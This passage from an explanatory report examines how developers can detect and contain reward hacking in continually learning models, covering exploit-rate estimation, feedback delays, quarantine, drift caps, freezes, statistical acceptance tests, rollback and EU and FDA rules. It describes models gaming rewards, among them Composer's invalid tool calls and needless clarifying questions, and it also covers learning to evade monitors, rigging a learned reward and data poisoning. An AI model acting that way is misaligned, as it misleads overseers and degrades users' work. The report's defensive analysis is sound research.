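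EleutherAI tried something similar for reward hacks:

1. The team fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits, without showing it any reasoning. This copy was the donor.
2. The donor solved coding problems and wrote out its reasoning, which often led to an exploit.
3. The team gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it finish.
4. Each resulting exploit counted in proportion to how likely the model was to write that opening itself, compared with the donor.

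The team then compared the estimates with rates it had measured directly, at several checkpoints during fine-tuning.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimated exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |

The early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, which would be dangerously reassuring. The estimates became reasonably close only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and some later ones exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a rate. The early estimates failed because the method sampled the wrong route to the hack: the donor's openings were about exploiting the problem, while the earliest exploits mostly looked accidental.

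The trend in the estimates was more useful. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later passed 10% from those that did not. However, there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that never passed 10% came from models that had not trained on exploits. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the trend would give a useful warning in reinforcement learning.

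Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into more common steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. They find prompts that produce fairly long answers, search near those for prompts that produce longer ones, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. A one-in-1,000 event might become three steps, each with a one-in-ten probability. The method requires behaviour that comes in degrees, but many hacks either succeed or fail. The prompts are also artificial, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

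### When feedback arrives late

Composer's users usually react to an edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result. If feedback takes six hours, a system that updates every ten minutes will have changed its weights 36 times by the time the feedback arrives. The developer must then either train on stale data or update less often. Updating less often would also give reviewers more time.

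Complaints can take much longer to arrive. Suppose a customer accepts a hacked edit when 1% of responses contain the hack, and reports the resulting bug a week later. With five-hour updates and the plain law, the share of responses containing the hack will pass 50% nearly five days before the report. Reviewers can read the transcript on the first day, but they have to spot the fault without knowing that the code will later fail.

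Late feedback can also make the newest checkpoint look better than it is, because users accept its edits within the hour but take longer to find the bugs it caused. A fair comparison would evaluate each checkpoint after the same length of time, for example by counting the edits users undid within a week. But with an update every five hours, more than 30 checkpoints would always be too new to have a full week of results.

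### What a developer would have to measure

To set a review schedule for a real system, a developer would need to know:

- **How much each update changes the model.** This includes the number of updates per day and how far behaviour moves on a fixed set of requests.
- **How quickly a hack spreads in that system.** The developer could plant a harmless loophole in an offline copy and train it several times with realistic rewards. Small models might make this affordable: Deng and colleagues' ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of their larger model.
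- **How rare a hack reviewers can detect.** This depends on how many transcripts they read and how many known hacks they and their monitors miss, measured separately for different kinds of users and tasks.
- **How long flags wait for a decision.** The busiest weeks matter more than the average, and the developer should check a sample of dismissed flags, since Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some.
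- **How long a repair takes.** A drill should run from the first alert until users are receiving sound weights again.
- **How late feedback arrives.** The developer needs the delay for bug reports and reversed edits as well as for acceptances.

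## Holding back, limiting and reversing updates

A model can keep learning a hack that nobody has noticed between reviews. Developers can limit the damage by holding back new data, testing each new checkpoint, or stopping the updates when the model has changed too much. If a hack gets through, they can roll the model back. The table applies these measures to Composer's two hacks, the invalid tool calls and the unnecessary clarifying questions.

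| Measure | Invalid tool calls | Unnecessary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of new data | Works if reviewers also see discarded examples | Works only if reviewers compare rates across batches |
| Tests on a candidate checkpoint | Work if they include tasks the model often fails | Work if they include clear requests that need no question |
| Release to a small share of users | Works if the developer counts tool errors | Catches a sudden rise but can miss a gradual one |
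| Cap on total drift | Works once enough errors build up | Catches a gradual rise, after some spread |
| Automatic freeze | Needs an alarm on tool errors | Needs an alarm on the editing rate |
| Rollback | Removes the habit, which returns unless developers repair the pipeline | Removes the habit, which returns unless developers repair the reward |

### What each gate can catch

A quarantine keeps new data out of training while monitors and people check it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a version in which a monitor must approve each output before the algorithm updates on it. According to the post, this would probably reduce capability only slightly. This check would not have stopped Composer's questions, because most of them looked reasonable one at a time.

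Holding a whole day's data together makes such patterns easier to see and may also help against sabotage. The same post warns that an attacker could feed a learning agent harmful examples one by one, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning. The post also says that the agent must not learn from the monitor's scores, since that would train it to get past the monitor.

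Tests on a candidate checkpoint can miss a reward hack if the tasks don't trigger it. Composer made invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so a test with only easy tasks would have missed this hack. Cursor already tested every checkpoint before release, but the model learnt both hacks from live use, so some checkpoints with early forms of the hacks probably passed those tests.

Releasing a checkpoint first to a few users shows how it behaves on real requests, but small changes take time to detect. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new checkpoint. The checkpoint would receive about 2,100 requests in five hours, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the editing rate from 60% to 57%. Detecting a fall to 59% would take nearly two days.

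A hack can grow large even if every checkpoint passes a comparison with the previous one. If the editing rate falls by one percentage point per checkpoint and the gate allows drops of up to two, the rate will have fallen by 20 points after 20 checkpoints, or about four days at Cursor's pace. Developers can cap total drift by comparing each checkpoint with the last one that people reviewed. With a cap of five points, updates would stop after about a day. Oxford AIGI proposes such a cap, with automatic re-evaluation when a model drifts too far.

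The cap can miss a hack that affects few users if it limits only the average change across all users. A common measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Suppose a hack rises from 0.1% to 50% of responses for 2% of users. Averaged over all users, the divergence is about 0.055. A harmless change of coding style from 50% to two-thirds of everyone's responses produces about the same figure. A cap loose enough to allow the style change would also allow the hack, so developers need separate caps for different groups of users and for behaviours that matter, such as changes to tests.

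Oxford AIGI also suggests tracking the internal features that produce safe behaviour. If researchers had identified 50 features behind a model's refusals, software could check them after every batch of updates and might find damage before it affected the model's behaviour. According to the essay, mature tools for this do not exist. Even if they did, intact refusal features would reveal little about whether the model asks too many questions.

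An automatic freeze stops all updates when a tracked measure crosses a threshold. Its main benefit is that the hack stops spreading while people investigate, so even updates every ten minutes could be manageable if the freeze starts early enough. False alarms do fairly little harm, since one a week, each stopping updates for a day, would block about 14% of updates. But a freeze does not remove what the model has already learnt, so the developer may also have to serve an older checkpoint to users during the investigation.

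### Accepting only updates that are very probably no worse

A gate can also demand statistical evidence before it accepts an update. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed a method for this. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and for a language model the weights determine it. The method works as follows:

1. The user sets a minimum average reward, usually an estimate of what the current policy earns, and an acceptable probability of error, δ, such as 5%.
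2. The program puts a fifth of the recorded interactions into a training set and uses them to find one candidate policy.
3. It uses the remaining interactions to estimate what the candidate would have earned.
4. It calculates a lower bound that the candidate's true average reward should exceed with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is at least the minimum, the program accepts the candidate. Otherwise it reports "no solution found" and the current policy stays in use.

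Keeping the test data separate matters because a search through many candidates is likely to turn up one that looks good by luck.

The third step estimates the candidate's reward without deploying it. The program does this by importance sampling, weighting each recorded reward by how likely the recorded actions are under the candidate relative to the policy that produced them. If X̄ is the average of n weighted rewards and s is their standard deviation, one version of the test accepts the candidate when

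X̄ − t·s/√n ≥ minimum reward,

where t depends on δ and n. This version assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. A stricter version drops that assumption but needs more data.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a grid puzzle, a standard car-control problem and a marketing task based on a large company's data. With δ at 5%, it never accepted a worse policy in two of the tasks and accepted one in less than 0.6% of cases in the third. The strict version found better policies for the car-control problem from 900 recorded attempts.

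Importance weights are much harder to use with language models, because each token counts as an action and the ratios multiply. If a candidate makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight for that answer is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. A few answers can then dominate the average. Developers can avoid the weights by releasing the candidate to a small share of users, though those users bear the risk.

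Frequent updates also weaken the guarantee. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy at no more than 2δ for any number of rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace. Keeping the bound at 5% over a year of updates every five hours would require a δ of about 0.003%. By the paper's strict formula, each test would need about three times as much data, which a busy service could probably supply. The guarantee also assumes that future users and tasks resemble past ones.

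None of this would catch a reward hack, because the test measures the same reward that the hack raises. Suppose Composer succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, so its average is 0.70. It then learns to make invalid calls on 20 of the 30 tasks it would have failed, and the pipeline discards those 20 attempts. The average becomes 70 out of 80, or 0.875. The test would accept this checkpoint as a clear improvement, and more data would only make the result more certain. The average would also rise if Composer asked questions that score zero instead of making edits that would score below zero.

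The test is more useful when developers apply it to a measure they don't reward. They could require 95% confidence that the share of clear requests ending in a working edit has not fallen by more than one percentage point. That check would have caught both hacks once they were common enough, but it would still miss faults that no measure covers.

Developers should also be careful about letting the reward change automatically. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, prove that an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot do this. A coding assistant, for example, might get users used to answering its questions. If the developer kept refitting the reward to those users' reactions, the process might no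 longer be unriggable. Keeping the reward fixed between reviews would at least give people a chance to notice the assistant's influence.

### What a rollback requires

A rollback needs a checkpoint from well before the alarm. If a takeover lasts 100 updates under the plain growth law, a hack that sets off an alarm at 10% was already at 1% about ten updates earlier. Returning to 0.2% would mean discarding about 49 updates, or ten days of learning at Cursor's pace. Anthropic's rollback in February lost only three days.

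Storage is probably not the main obstacle for a single model. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving one every five hours adds up to about 3.5 petabytes a year. Developers could keep every recent checkpoint and only one a week from earlier months. To resume training smoothly, they would also need the training program's records, such as its running averages of past updates.

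Developers also need to know which data went into each update and which checkpoint produced that data. Oxford AIGI recommends keeping detailed logs of what a model learns in deployment. After correcting the reward, developers can use these logs to rescore old rollouts and recover some of the legitimate learning that a rollback discarded. The logs have to include examples that the pipeline left out of training. If Cursor had deleted Composer's invalid calls, it could not have rescored them as failures.

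The same records would show which later datasets and shared notes also need cleaning.

Other software may have come to depend on the newer version. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank, gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the scores to decide when to alert staff. An update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. Rolling back the first system could cause the same problem.

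Rollback becomes much harder when a developer maintains many adapted copies. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If 10,000 customers each had a copy that learnt separately, reading 300 transcripts per copy would mean reading three million. Each copy might also need a different restore date, and a small customer might not produce enough data for a useful test. According to the LessWrong post, storing many snapshots could become too expensive if agents also have large memories.

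Separate copies keep a hack from spreading, unless they share data or notes, and developers can compare an affected copy with the unaffected ones. One compromise is to give every customer the same reviewed model plus their own small set of extra weights. Developers could then roll back one customer's copy just by discarding its extra weights.

### The cost of waiting

Quarantine makes data stale if training continues in the meantime. Suppose users want Composer to ask questions on 10% of requests, and it asks on 5%. Each batch of data from this version produces an update that raises the rate by 3 percentage points. With a ten-hour quarantine and five-hour updates, three batches from the same version build up before the first update. Applied one after another, they raise the rate to 14%, because the second and third batches don't reflect the changes already made. Fresh data collected after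 the first update would have shown that the rate was 8% and needed to rise only 2 more points.

Jackson and colleagues give this overshoot from stale data as a reason for their fast cycle. A quarantine meant to prevent reward hacking could therefore make some over-optimisation worse. Developers can correct for stale data with importance weights, but these are unreliable for long answers.

A developer could instead stop updating the model while holding the data. If the developer made one update a day, no larger than each of Cursor's five-hour updates, a hack that needs 100 updates would take 100 days. Under the plain law, an alarm triggered when the hack appeared in 10% of responses would leave about 32 hours, instead of 7, before it appeared in half. That is enough time for a one-day repair, but legitimate learning would also slow by the same factor.

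Making updates smaller, like making them rarer, slows the hack and honest learning equally. Smaller updates keep the data fresher and give developers more checkpoints to choose from in a rollback, but rarer updates leave more time to test each checkpoint. Small updates also make a gradual change easier to miss, so developers need to cap the total drift.

Delaying release has a similar drawback. If training runs a week ahead of what users see, the newest data comes from a checkpoint about 34 updates old. To avoid this, training has to wait until users have the new checkpoint. A cautious developer might collect data for a day, check it overnight, compute one update, try it on 1% of users for a day and then release it to everyone. Each cycle would then take two or three days instead of five hours.

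This delay seems acceptable for a coding assistant. Cursor reported improvements of around 2 to 3% on its two measures of users' reactions, and users could probably wait a few weeks for gains of that size. Faster updates are easier to justify when the world changes quickly, for example if a new kind of fraud makes yesterday's model unsafe.

### Daily character training and bounded updates

The LessWrong post proposes that companies give a continually learning model a small amount of character training each day before redeploying it, on a cycle similar to Cursor's. That would again put safety training after the latest capability training. The post expresses cautious optimism that character training will become harder to override, but says it is unclear whether methods that let a model keep learning skills will work as well for alignment.

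Character training leaves the faulty reward in place. If a day of live use raises a hack's log-odds by 0.3 and the evening's training lowers them by 0.2, the hack still spreads, but at a third of its former speed. In the earlier experiment with GPT-OSS-20b, character training did not prevent hacking, but it was done only once, before the reinforcement learning. Daily sessions might do more against the wider misconduct that can follow from hacking, provided they include agentic tasks as well as conversations. Each session is also an update, so the developer should run the release tests after it.

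The post also expresses hope that companies will not publicly release agents with unbounded updates. It predicts that they will keep such agents mostly in-house, share them only with trusted partners, and release fixed snapshots as often as they can evaluate them thoroughly. Customers would get much of what the agent had learnt, and each snapshot would not change after testing.

The post itself raises several difficulties with this. Once continual learning is widespread, open-source developers will probably release unbounded agents, and if these are much more capable, companies may feel they have to do the same. Some of the hardest work, such as cancer research, may need unbounded changes to the weights. Evaluating snapshots regularly would also take a lot of resources. Keeping the agents in-house protects the public more than it protects the company, whose own staff would work with the least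 restricted version.

For most products, these objections do not seem strong enough to justify unbounded updates. The post itself says readable and bounded learning could plausibly handle most office work. A bound also doesn't have to be permanent, because developers can move the reference point forward after each full review.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. This requirement could cover a hack whose rollouts become training data, but the article does not mention faulty rewards or set a schedule for checks.

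Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning don't count as one if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the assessment must also have covered them. CERRE concludes that online learning can qualify for this exception if its effects stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

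The exception works like a cap on drift, but providers have considerable control over the cap. CERRE notes that they can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, they also carry out the assessment themselves. Suppose a hiring tool learns from recruiters' choices, and its documentation limits how far recruiters' agreement with its rankings may fall. A hack that increased their agreement would stay within the limit.

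These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the exception for learning systems unchanged. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For most systems already on the market when the duties begin, the Act will apply only if their design later changes significantly. The amended provision doesn't specify whether months of learning would count as such a change.

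A general coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk rules. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems typically have no initial conformity assessment, so they have no approved baseline for measuring drift. It is also unclear how the Act treats a trial release to a small share of users. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE warns that treating every such trial as a release could burden companies with short update cycles, but that too broad an exemption would weaken the Act. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification.

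The Act also provides for monitoring after release. According to a recital in the AI Act Explorer, this should help providers deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning. Providers must report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property, but a gradual rise in clarifying questions would not qualify.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a change control plan with its device and, once the FDA has authorised both, make the planned changes without applying again. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. US law has provided for such plans since 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), builds on that law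 but is not binding.

The 2024 version of the FDA's guidance explicitly covers devices that update automatically. The FDA suggests setting boundaries on those updates and asks manufacturers to state how often they will happen and whether every device will change in the same way. It also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and that the test data be independent of the training data. A significant change outside the plan would probably need a new application.

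Testing updates on independent data could stop some reward hacks. For example, a skin-cancer model that learns from whether doctors accept its readings might start to match their first impressions. Doctors would accept more of its readings, but a test against biopsy results could show that its accuracy had fallen below the required level, and the update would fail. The update could still pass if the model became less accurate only for a group of patients that the test set barely covered. The manufacturer could then release it under the authorised plan without another FDA review.
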